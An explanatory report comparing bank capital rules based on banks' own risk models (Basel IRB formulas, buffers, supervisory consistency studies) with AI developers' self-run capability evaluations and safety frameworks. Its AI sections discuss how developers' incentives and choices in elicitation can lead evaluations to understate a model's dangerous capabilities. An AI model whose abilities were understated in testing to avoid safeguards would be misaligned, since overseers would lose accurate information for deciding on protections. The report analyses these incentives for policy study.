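# Bank internal risk models and developer-run AI evaluations: rules triggered by a firm's own measurements

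## Why banks and AI developers are allowed to measure their own risk

A self-measured trigger is a rule that takes effect when a quantity reaches a set level, and the firm bound by the rule measures that quantity. A speed limit is different because the police measure the speed. For example, the law requires large banks to keep a minimum of their own funds against their risks, and for about two decades many of them have used their own statistical models to work out how risky their lending is. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have set similar rules for themselves. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger precautions if a model's abilities reach a set level.

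### Capital and the capital ratio

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Its capital, the owners' stake, is what it owns (loans, bonds, cash) minus what it owes (mainly deposits). When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first, and depositors lose nothing until it is gone. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, explains that governments care about capital because they insure deposits and lend to banks in trouble, so capital also protects public money from a bank's losses.

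How much capital a bank needs depends on what it owns. A government bond will almost certainly be repaid, but a loan to a struggling company may not be, so regulators give each type of asset a risk weight. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its weight. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, and the international minimum is 8%.

A hypothetical small bank has $1,000 million of assets and $940 million of deposits, and so $60 million of capital. US regulators use the weights below for these kinds of asset.

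| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Deposits at other US banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to businesses | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 520 |

The capital ratio is 60 divided by 520, or 11.5%. If $25 million of the business loans go bad and the bank recovers nothing, capital drops to $35 million, risk-weighted assets drop to $495 million, and the ratio falls to 7.1%, which is below the minimum. A US bank in this position cannot pay dividends, has 45 days to give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital, and faces limits on its growth.

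If the bank in the same example estimates the risk of its business loans itself and arrives at a weight of 60%, its risk-weighted assets are $400 million and its ratio is 15%. After the same $25 million loss, the ratio is 9.1%, which is still above the minimum, so no restrictions apply. The loans, the loss and the capital are identical in both versions. If 60% is the right weight, the first version required the bank to hold more capital than its risks justified, but if 60% is too low, the bank is still paying dividends when it should be under restrictions.

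### From fixed weights to banks' own models

The international rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that was founded in 1974 and now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Its first capital accord, Basel I, published in 1988, introduced the 8% minimum and sorted assets into a handful of classes with fixed weights. Banks could look up the weights in a table and had very little to estimate.

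Regulators first allowed banks to use their own models in 1996, but only for market risk, the risk that prices of traded assets move against the bank. Basel II, which the Basel Committee agreed in June 2004, extended this to ordinary lending, where most of the risk is. A bank could stay on the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the weights, or, with its supervisor's approval, move to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Under IRB, the regulator's formula calculates the weight from the bank's own estimates, such as the probability that a given borrower defaults within a year. The introduction to *Basel II* (2004) calls this greater use of internal assessments "a significant innovation", but the same text does not accept banks' full models of credit risk.

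At the peak of the 2007–09 financial crisis, according to the Basel Committee, a wide range of people lost faith in the capital ratios that banks were reporting. Basel III followed in two stages. The 2010 stage mostly raised the amount and quality of capital required, and it added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures and ignores risk weights. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) then reported that banks agreed well on which borrowers were riskier than others, but much less on how risky any of them were. The 2017 stage barred internal models for some assets and set minimum values for the estimates used for others. It also created the output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach. For the small bank above, the floor is $377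 million.

Regulators are still moving away from internal models. In the United States, only the nine largest banks have to use the model-based method, and in March 2026 regulators proposed replacing it while keeping internal models for market risk. As of December 1, 2026, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its version of Basel III, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

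### Thresholds for AI models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It consists mainly of conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly this example: if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, monitor the model in real time and restrict how people can use it. The "if" half describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which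 the framework requires stronger safeguards.

A developer checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running a capability evaluation, which is a test, or a set of tests and judgements, of whether the model has the relevant ability. Some evaluations are like exams, with questions that biologists have written and marked. Others are closer to experiments. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it ran trials of how much access to the model helped novices and checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

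A test of this kind shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A model can fail a task it could have done because the prompt was clumsy or a tool was missing. Developers call the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the reader knows how hard they tried to elicit it.

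METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and companies began publishing them that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had compared twelve. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions under which the company would hold back a model's release, and seven stated an intention to elicit full capabilities during testing.

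### The case for letting the firm measure

The people who designed these arrangements had two main reasons for letting firms measure their own risk, even though the rules use those measurements to restrain the same firms. Both reasons are better documented for banks than for AI developers.

One reason is that crude measures distort behaviour. In the 1980s, US regulators required banks to hold capital equal to a fixed share of total assets. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks responded by buying higher-yielding (and so generally riskier) assets, which needed no more capital than safe ones, and by expanding business that did not appear on the balance sheet. Basel I's weights partly fixed this, but the same problem remained within each asset class. Loans to solid and shaky companies needed the same capital, so banks had a reason to shed loans to solid companies and keep the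 riskier ones. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) describe the old system as a flat tax and the model-based one as a tax on pollution, which rises with the harm. They test whether the model-based system works as intended, but accept that, with perfect information and enforcement, charging by actual risk should be better for everyone.

The crude measure in AI is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Anyone with the developer's records can count it, and can forecast it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A strict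 rule based on compute alone would burden a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. It would presumably also push developers to reach the same abilities with less compute, as the flat capital rule pushed banks to move assets off their balance sheets, though the evidence for that kind of shift comes from banking.

Other industries measure risk itself, not just capabilities. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues would like AI developers to do the same eventually, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, so for now they recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger. While a bank estimates the chance of a loss, an AI developer establishes what a model can do, without establishing how likely anyone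 is to do harm with it.

Regulators also delegate because the firm has the data and the skill. A bank knows its borrowers' payment histories and has staff whose job is to judge them. When supervisors published Basel II in 2004, they believed the leading banks were managing risk with methods well ahead of the 1988 rules. *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements, also presents the new approach as a way to make banks better at managing risk, because a bank that measured its risks more fully and accurately could earn a lower capital requirement. Measuring these risks would be an enormous task for a supervisor. Behn and colleagues note that many banks on the IRB approach run more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters between them.

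The argument from access is even stronger for AI developers than for banks. Frameworks commonly call for testing during training, when the model exists only on the developer's machines. The developer also knows best how to prompt the model and which tools to give it. The argument from skill is weaker, because a bank understands defaults as well as its borrowers, while a developer may know rather little about the weapons its model could help someone build. Judging whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a pathogen takes a biologist, and METR describes assessments for which outside experts had to help write the questions.

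### What a high reading costs

Both arrangements have the same weakness, which is that they give the firm an incentive to produce low measurements. If a bank's model shows that its loans are riskier, the bank must raise capital from shareholders, retain profits it could have paid as dividends, or lend less. If an evaluation shows that an AI model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to build and run extra safeguards, and may have to delay the release while competitors go ahead. The Basel Committee acknowledges in *Finalising Basel III* (2017) that "incentives exist to minimise risk weights" when internal models set the requirement. Koessler and colleagues make the same objection to risk thresholds in AI, which may reward artificially low estimates. Capability thresholds reduce the problem only to the extent that capabilities are harder to understate than risks.

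A bank or AI developer can understate its risk without anyone lying. Building a risk model means making many small choices, such as which years of data to use or how to treat a borrower with a thin record, and several answers may be defensible. An AI evaluation involves similar choices, such as how many attempts the model gets and when to stop improving the prompts. If the firm chooses the cheaper option a little more often than it should, the reported risk or capability will be lower than the real one, whether or not anyone intended it.

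Capital rules exist because a bank does not bear all the losses from its own failure and, left to itself, would take too much risk. A firm with that incentive also has a reason to measure its risk less carefully. Banks still have some reason to measure well, since a bank that misjudges its borrowers loses its own money first. A similar incentive is harder to see for an AI developer. If it misjudges how much a model helps someone trying to poison people, the mistake does not affect its accounts, at least until a disaster happens.

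So the argument for letting firms make precise measurements of their own risk holds only under certain conditions, as economists pointed out early on. Behn and colleagues quote Anil Kashyap, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein, who wrote in 2008 that risk-based capital works only if banks' models give "accurate and not-easily-manipulated estimates" of the risks. Behn and colleagues also cite an older argument by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a coarse rule can beat a refined one when the refined one is hard to enforce. On that view, the flat tax might still be the better choice despite its distortions, depending on how much firms understate their risks and how well somebody else can catch them doing it.

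### Who writes the rule

The largest formal difference between the two cases is who sets the trigger. A bank calculates its own capital ratio, but it does not choose the 8% minimum. That minimum comes from the Basel accords, which have no legal force of their own until national authorities turn them into binding rules. The bank reports its ratio to a supervisor who approved its models, can examine its books, and can restrict its business.

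An AI developer mostly chooses for itself which dangers to track, where to set each threshold, how to test for it, and what to do afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of the measures in these frameworks remain voluntary. The law has begun to limit these choices, though only slightly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers its thresholds and how it assesses them, and the National Law Review lists that duty among those already in effect. In Europe, developers who sign the code of practice under the AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU's disclosures go to regulators, whereas California's go on the company's website. The California statute still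 lets the developer decide where its thresholds should be.

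## How a bank's own estimates set its capital requirement

A bank on the IRB approach supplies the inputs to the regulator's formula but cannot change the formula. For a loan to a company, the inputs are how likely the borrower is to default, how much it would owe at default, what share of that debt the bank would lose, and how long the loan has to run.

### Grading the borrower

The bank first grades the borrower, much as a rating agency would. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the international rulebook's section on this method, requires at least seven grades for borrowers that have not defaulted and one for those that have. A grade should reflect how well the company would cope with bad economic conditions, and the bank must grade more cautiously when it knows less about the borrower.

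Each grade has a probability of default (PD), the share of its borrowers that the bank expects to default within a year. A borrower is in default once it is more than 90 days late on a material debt to the bank, or once the bank thinks it is unlikely to pay in full. Banks can estimate PDs by using their own records, by matching their grades to a rating agency's and using the agency's default rates, or by averaging the output of a statistical model. In each case the PD should be a long-run average based on at least five years of data that include good and bad years.

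Suppose a grade has 200 borrowers every year, and over five years 1, 1, 2, 5 and 1 of them default. The yearly default rates average 1%, so the PD is 1%. If only one borrower had defaulted in the fourth year, the PD would be 0.6%. Because a few defaults can change the estimate this much, the bank must add a margin of conservatism that grows with the likely error, which the bank also has to estimate.

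Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would not get back, including the costs of collection and of waiting for the money. If a company defaults owing €100 million, and the bank recovers €60 million but spends €5 million on lawyers, the LGD is 45% before any allowance for the delay. The estimate has to reflect a downturn if one would raise the loss, since collateral tends to sell for less in a recession.

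Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at the time of default. For a fully drawn loan, this is roughly the balance. EAD is harder to estimate for a credit line, because the company may draw more before it defaults. If it has used €60 million of a €100 million line, and the bank expects it to draw half of the rest before a default, the EAD is €80 million.

### Foundation and advanced approaches

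The IRB approach has two versions, which differ in how many of these numbers the bank estimates. Under the foundation approach, the bank estimates the PD and the regulator supplies the rest. The current rules set the LGD of an ordinary unsecured loan at 40% for most companies and 45% for banks and other financial firms, and they fix the maturity of most loans at 2.5 years. Under the advanced approach, the bank also estimates the LGD and EAD, and it calculates the maturity from the loan's payment schedule.

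The Basel Committee now bars banks from using the advanced version for loans to other financial firms and to companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million. Loans to individuals have no foundation version, so a bank that uses IRB for its mortgages or credit cards must estimate PD, LGD and EAD itself.

### The formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula for corporate loans and the reasoning behind it. PD and LGD are decimals, so 1% is 0.01, and M is the maturity in years.

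Correlation: R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

Stressed PD: S = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

Maturity factor: F = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Capital per euro of exposure: K = LGD × (S − PD) × F

Risk-weighted assets: RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one) is no higher than x. G is the inverse of N, so it converts a probability to the corresponding x.

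The stressed PD is the core of the formula. The bank enters a PD for an average year, but capital is meant for terrible years, so the formula converts the average-year PD into a stressed one. The conversion uses a simple model of default, which Robert Merton proposed in 1974 and Oldrich Vasicek extended to whole portfolios. A company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes at the end of the year. The change in the value of its assets depends on both the state of the economy, which affects every borrower, and the company's own luck. The change is √R × Z + √(1 − R) × ε, where Z is the economy and ε is the company's luck, each drawn independently from the bell curve. The company defaults if the change is below G(PD), which happens with probability PD.

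To find the stressed PD, the formula sets Z to −G(0.999), or about −3.09, a level so bad that the economy does worse only once in a thousand years. S is the probability that the company defaults at that level because its own luck is not good enough to make up for the economy.

Z is the "single risk factor". In a portfolio of many small loans, the borrowers' individual luck averages out and only the economy moves total losses. The capital for a loan therefore depends on that loan alone, and a bank can simply add up the requirements for its loans. The Basel Committee wanted this property because it thought accounting for each bank's actual mix of loans would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a result, a bank that has lent heavily to one industry has the same capital requirement as one that has spread otherwise identical loans widely, and its supervisor has to deal with the concentration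 separately.

R, the asset correlation, measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. It falls from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest, on the assumption that riskier companies are more likely to fail for reasons of their own. R is also up to four percentage points lower for companies with sales under €50 million, and 1.25 times as high for large financial firms. The regulator sets these values using default data from supervisors in the G10 countries.

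The regulator also sets the 99.9% confidence level, which means a bank should suffer losses greater than its capital only once in a thousand years on average. The Basel Committee says it chose such a high level partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates of PD, LGD and EAD.

The formula subtracts the PD from the stressed PD because capital is for losses beyond the average. Banks should cover average losses through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

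The maturity factor raises the requirement for longer loans because the borrower's credit quality has more time to deteriorate. The effect is proportionally larger for safe borrowers because their credit quality can decline further. The Committee derived the constants in b by fitting a statistical curve to the output of a more detailed credit model.

The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%. Multiplying the capital requirement by 12.5 converts it into risk-weighted assets, so 8% of the result equals the original requirement.

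### A €100 million loan

The table works through the formula for a fully drawn loan of €100 million to a large company, first at a PD of 1% and then at 0.5%. The loan has an LGD of 45% and 2.5 years to run.

| | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Stressed PD (S) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the stressed year | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
| Less average loss | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
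| Loss beyond the average | €5.86 million | €4.17 million |
| Maturity factor (F) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | €92.3 million | €69.6 million |

The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists the same risk weights, 92.32% and 69.61%. Halving the PD lowers the bank's capital requirement by €1.8 million, or about a quarter.

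The saving would be larger if the correlation and the maturity factor did not also change with the PD. With both held at their values for a PD of 1%, the risk weight at a PD of 0.5% would be 58%. The formula gives a safer borrower a higher correlation, which raises the risk weight to 66%, and a higher maturity factor, which raises it to 70%. These adjustments are meant to describe borrowers that really are safer, but they also offset part of the capital saving when a bank underestimates its PDs.

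If a bank enters a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%, its capital no longer meets the 99.9% confidence level. Suppose the bank holds only many small loans of this kind. Ignoring the maturity factor, the lower figure gives it enough capital and provisions to survive a year in which 9.8% of its borrowers default. According to the formula's own model, the default rate among borrowers with a PD of 1% exceeds that level about once in 250 years, so the bank is about four times as likely to fail as the regulator intended.

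### Why small changes to small PDs matter most

As the PD increases, the risk weight rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly (a concave curve). The next table shows the effect of halving the PD from several starting points, using the Basel Committee's published weights for the same kind of loan.

| PD before and after | Risk weight before | Risk weight after | Capital saved |
|---|---|---|---|
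| 0.10% to 0.05% | 29.65% | 19.65% | 34% |
| 0.50% to 0.25% | 69.61% | 49.47% | 29% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 92.32% | 69.61% | 25% |
| 2% to 1% | 114.86% | 92.32% | 20% |
| 4% to 2% | 139.58% | 114.86% | 18% |

The pattern in the last column does not hold at high PDs. Halving a PD of 10% saves 22%, because at that level the correlation is close to its minimum and hardly changes. But few banks would want many borrowers this likely to default within a year.

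The difference is much larger in absolute terms. On a €100 million loan, lowering the PD by a hundredth of a percentage point saves about €160,000 of capital if the PD is between 0.05% and 0.10%, but about €8,000 if it is between 4% and 5%. A bank that wanted to reduce its requirement by slightly lowering its PD estimates would therefore start with its safest borrowers, and Behn and colleagues use this in their test of whether banks understated their risks.

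The requirement is proportional to LGD and to EAD, but not to PD. If a bank lowers its LGD estimate by a tenth, it needs a tenth less capital, whatever the PD. For example, *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), gives a risk weight of 82.06% at a PD of 1% and the current foundation LGD of 40% for ordinary companies. That is exactly eight-ninths of the figure at an LGD of 45%.

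Under the advanced approach, the effects of errors in different inputs multiply. If the true figures are a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, a bank that enters 0.5% and 40% gets a risk weight of 61.88% instead of 92.32%. It then holds a third less capital than it should, though either estimate might look reasonable on its own.

### From a low estimate to a missed trigger

The rules restrict a bank when its capital ratio is too low, not directly because of its PDs. An error in the PDs affects whether the restrictions apply by changing the bank's total risk-weighted assets.

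Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and reports €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, for a capital ratio of 10%. If accurate estimates would have produced €125 billion, the bank has understated its risk-weighted assets by 20%, and its true ratio is 8%. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, estimate that bias in banks' reported figures can lower risk-weighted assets by up to 20%.

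Plausible estimates can produce an understatement of a fifth. If all the bank's assets were loans like the one above, with a true PD of 1%, an estimate of 0.57% would be enough. If the true PD were 0.10%, an estimate of just under 0.07% would be enough, a difference of about three defaults a year among 10,000 companies.

The bank's options depend on where its ratio stands against the 8% minimum and a buffer above it. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, at least 4.5 percentage points of the minimum must be common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first. The Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* adds a buffer of 2.5 percentage points, also in common equity. A bank whose ratio falls within the buffer can carry on its business, but it may pay out only part of its earnings as dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

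If all of the example bank's capital is common equity, its buffer runs from 8% to 10.5%. The table shows how the bank's right to pay out earnings changes with the measurement when capital is fixed at €10 billion.

| Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) | Capital ratio | Most it may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95.2 | Above 10.5% | No limit from the buffer |
| 95.2 to 101.3 | 9.875% to 10.5% | 60% of earnings |
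| 101.3 to 108.1 | 9.25% to 9.875% | 40% |
| 108.1 to 115.9 | 8.625% to 9.25% | 20% |
| 115.9 to 125 | 8% to 8.625% | Nothing |
| Above 125 | Below 8% | Nothing, and the bank is in breach of the minimum |

If the bank earned €1 billion, it could pay out €600 million based on its reported figures, but nothing based on accurate ones. Any further loss would then take it below the minimum. To reach a true capital ratio of 10%, it would have to raise €2.5 billion of new capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by a fifth.

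The limits are deliberately mild near the top of the buffer, because the Basel Committee expects banks to draw on it when they make losses and does not want the top of the buffer to become the real minimum. A bank can also pay out more than its limit if it raises new capital equal to the excess from private investors. Very large banks have to hold more capital on top of the buffer, as do banks in countries where regulators think that lending has grown too fast.

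The consequences of falling below the minimum depend on national law. The United States sorts banks into categories by their capital, under a system called prompt corrective action. The restrictions get more severe as a bank's category falls, according to *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019) from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. A total ratio of 10% meets one of the FDIC's conditions for the top category, "well capitalized", but a ratio of 8% does not.

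A bank below 8% is undercapitalized. It faces limits on dividends and growth and must submit a capital plan. It also needs its regulator's approval before it buys another company, opens a branch or enters a new line of business, according to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Capital Adequacy* (2010), a handbook for examiners of savings institutions. If its capital falls further, the regulator restricts its activities and its payments on subordinated debt, which ranks behind its other borrowing.

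Regulators act in stages to deal with a weak bank while doing so is still cheap for the deposit insurance fund. This depends on the reported ratio falling in time. Suppose a US bank with the same figures as the example, in dollars, loses $1.5 billion and its risk-weighted assets don't change. Its true ratio is now 6.8%, but its reported ratio is 8.5%, so it doesn't have to give the regulator a capital plan and can still open branches and buy competitors.

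## What supervisors found when they compared banks' models

A bank can have a low average risk weight because it makes safe loans or because it underestimates their risk, and a supervisor cannot tell which from the figure alone. Comparing banks helps only if the supervisor can hold the real risk constant. From 2012 the Basel Committee and the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, tried to do this in three ways. They compared banks' average risk weights after adjusting for what each bank held, asked many banks to rate the same borrowers, and gave banks the same imaginary portfolio of traded assets to assess.

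### Comparing average risk weights

The first design uses data that banks already report to their supervisors, so it can cover many banks with little extra work. *Interim results of the EBA review of the consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2013) used figures from December 2011 for 89 banks in 16 countries. It compared what it called the global charge, which adds 12.5 times expected losses to risk-weighted assets and divides the sum by total exposure. The measure includes expected losses because banks on the IRB approach have to cover those too. If two banks each have exposures of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 40, but one expects to lose 1 and the other 3, their global charges are 52.5% and 77.5%.

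The charge was about 17% at the 5th percentile of banks and 87% at the 95th, a spread of 70 percentage points. The EBA then recalculated the spread as if every bank had the average bank's balance-sheet structure, adding one feature of that structure at a time.

| Feature set to the average (cumulative) | Spread in percentage points | Banks with a charge of 35% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 45% |
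| Share of exposures on the standardised approach | 75.4 | 49% |
| Average risk weight of those exposures | 61.8 | 56% |
| Mix of governments, banks, companies and retail customers under IRB | 46.9 | 74% |
| Share of IRB loans already in default | 29.1 | 90% |

The adjustments removed 58% of the spread for the whole sample and 48% for the 20 largest banks. The EBA summarised this as about half.

An example from the same study shows why the mix matters. One bank has 90% of its exposure in retail loans, charged at 42%, and 10% in corporate loans, charged at 30%. Another has 10% in retail loans, charged at 40%, and 90% in corporate loans, charged at 30%. Their overall charges are 40.8% and 31%. If the first bank had the second bank's mix, its charge would be 31.2%, so almost all of the gap comes from what the banks hold rather than how they measure it.

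The unexplained half, the remaining 29.1 points, comes from differences within each asset class, mostly in corporate and retail lending. A bank with a high charge on its corporate loans may have a strict model, but it may also lend to weaker companies or take less collateral, and average risk weights cannot separate these explanations. The EBA was more careful about the cause than journalists, who blamed the models. GlobalCapital ran the headline *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA*, and Fox Business' *EU watchdog worried about how banks add up risks* attributed that half to how banks calibrated their models.

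The EBA thought that some of the explained half might also reflect differences in practice rather than in risk, such as how banks treat defaulted loans or which exposures they leave on the standardised approach.

The Basel Committee used the same kind of comparison in its July 2013 study, with supervisory data from more than 100 large banks. It concluded that the broad composition of banks' assets explained most of the variation in average risk weights, as the rules intend. But the practices of banks and their supervisors also caused material variation, and to measure it the Committee needed banks to assess the same risks.

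### Asking banks to rate the same borrowers

A company has the same probability of defaulting in the next year whichever bank lends to it, so if two banks report different PDs for it, the difference comes from the banks. Differences in LGD are harder to interpret, since one bank may have better collateral than the other. In the second part of the July 2013 study, 32 large international banks supplied their estimates for the same set of governments, banks and companies.

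The banks largely agreed on the order of the borrowers from safest to riskiest, but they assigned different levels of PD and LGD, and capital depends on the levels rather than the order. In the hypothetical example below, two banks rank three companies in the same order, but Bank B's PDs are half of Bank A's. The risk weights are those the Basel Committee published for corporate loans with an LGD of 45% and 2.5 years to maturity.

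| Borrower | Bank A's PD | Risk weight | Bank B's PD | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong company | 0.10% | 29.65% | 0.05% | 19.65% |
| Middling company | 0.50% | 69.61% | 0.25% | 49.47% |
| Weak company | 2% | 114.86% | 1% | 92.32% |
| Average, for loans of equal size | | 71.4% | | 53.8% |

Bank B needs a quarter less capital than Bank A for the same three loans. A bank that held only these loans and had a capital ratio of 10% using Bank A's estimates would have a ratio of 13.3% using Bank B's. A supervisor who checked only how the banks ranked the loans would find nothing wrong with either.

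The Basel Committee calculated that differences between banks' models could move the reported capital ratios of some outliers by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. Most banks' ratios fell within a narrower range.

The 2-point variation is large enough that, for the outliers, the choice of model could determine whether dividend restrictions applied. Under the buffer rules described earlier, a bank whose capital is all common equity faces no limit on its dividends at a ratio of 12% and can pay none at 8%.

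Ranking borrowers by risk is easier than estimating their default rates because it takes less evidence. A bank can see from two companies' accounts that one has more debt and thinner profits, but to estimate how often companies like that default, it needs to have seen some of them default. The Committee thought the scarcity of defaults among the borrowers in its exercise might be one reason for the differences between banks' estimates.

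Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers in its safest grade, and their true annual PD is 0.10%. It should expect five defaults in five years. Even if borrowers default independently, there is about a one-in-eight chance that it will see two or fewer, which would suggest a PD of 0.04% or less. In practice, a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so a run of good years can mislead the bank even more. LGD is harder still to estimate, because only the few borrowers that default provide any data.

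The pattern across asset classes fits this explanation only loosely. Banks' estimates were closest for companies and furthest apart for governments, which have very little default history. But the borrowers studied in all three classes were of a kind that seldom defaults, so the study could not show how much banks' estimates would differ for riskier borrowers. The EBA ran a similar exercise in the second half of 2012, with 35 banks in 13 countries according to Compliance Week. The EBA (2013) likewise described governments, financial institutions and large companies as especially challenging for banks because of the limited data.

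This design does not work for households or small firms, because few of them borrow from many banks at once. The Basel Committee (2016) studied lending to retail customers and small and medium-sized businesses by comparing 35 large banks' estimates with what had happened to each bank's own borrowers. Averaged across the banks, PDs corresponded reasonably well to actual default rates, but LGDs corresponded less well to actual losses. Such an average can look good even if some banks' estimates are much too low, as long as others are too high.

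### Giving banks the same trading portfolio

Banks also use models to measure the risk of assets they hold for trading, such as shares, bonds and derivatives. The main measure is value-at-risk, which the capital rules define as the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. Supervisors multiply this figure by at least 3 to set a bank's capital requirement, and can use a higher multiplier for particular banks.

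Supervisors can compare banks' models for traded assets by asking every bank to run the same hypothetical portfolio through its model. Because the positions and dates are the same, all the differences in the results come from the models, the supervisors' adjustments, or mistakes in entering the portfolio. Loans to real companies are harder to compare this way because each bank knows different things about a borrower's history.

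For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013), 15 banks calculated the risk of 26 portfolios, most of them made up of simple positions. *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that some banks' figures were 3% of the median and others more than 2,500% of it. These extremes are a poor guide to a whole bank's capital, because the banks disagreed most on narrow positions and less as portfolios became more diversified.

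For a diversified portfolio, about a quarter of the total variation came from the multipliers supervisors set. A higher multiplier raises a bank's requirement, so that part of the variation was due to supervisors' caution rather than lenient modelling. Supervisors usually did not disclose these decisions. The Basel Committee also found that banks' published information about their trading risks was too poor for investors to judge how far differences in risk-weighted assets reflected differences in risk.

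The Basel Committee's second trading study, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, followed in December 2013. It covered 17 banks from nine jurisdictions and used more complicated portfolios than the first. International teams of supervisors also visited six of the banks to ask about their models. The largest portfolio pooled the simple and complex portfolios from the main part of the exercise. Banks' capital requirements for it ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, with an average of €14.3 million. For a portfolio of only the simpler positions, the range was €8.6 million to €18.5 million.

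Supervisors' multipliers no longer explained much of the variation between banks. The multipliers differed less than in the first study, and when the Committee set them all to 3, the range for the largest portfolio did not change. The Committee attributed the vast majority of the variation to modelling choices that its standards allowed.

One of the most important choices was how many years of market prices to use. A model that draws on a short, calm period will predict smaller losses than one whose data include a crash. Another was how to combine risks. Losses on some positions tend to coincide with gains on others, so the value-at-risk of a portfolio is lower than the sum of its parts. For the largest portfolio, the reduction ranged from 60% to 87%. If the parts added up to €100 million, a 60% reduction would give a value-at-risk of €40 million, and an 87% reduction would give €13 million.

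The Committee also recalculated value-at-risk with the same data period for every bank and the same methods for two other steps. That removed about a third of the variability. The rest came from banks disagreeing about how much the same portfolio would have gained or lost over the same dates.

Ten banks also tested portfolios of hedged positions in securitised debt, a complex business that most of them were winding down. Results varied more for these portfolios than for ordinary trading. The "standardised" charge, which the rules used to set a minimum for the banks' own models, varied most. Although the charge was called standardised, all ten banks calculated it using their own estimates of probability of default and loss given default.

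These results show how far apart models can be, but the Committee warned against reading them as the actual variation between banks. A test portfolio contains far fewer positions than a real one, and the test's designers choose which ones to include, so the results can be misleading. For the securitised portfolios, for example, the minimum mattered in only four of 68 test results, but four of the ten banks said that it determined the requirement for their real positions.

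### European banks in 2026

The EBA now compares banks' estimates every year. Under Article 78(4) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a supervisor must investigate if a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, or if banks' methods have so little in common that their results vary widely. The supervisor must take corrective action if a bank's approach understates its capital requirement for reasons other than differences in risk, but the directive does not require this for overstatements.

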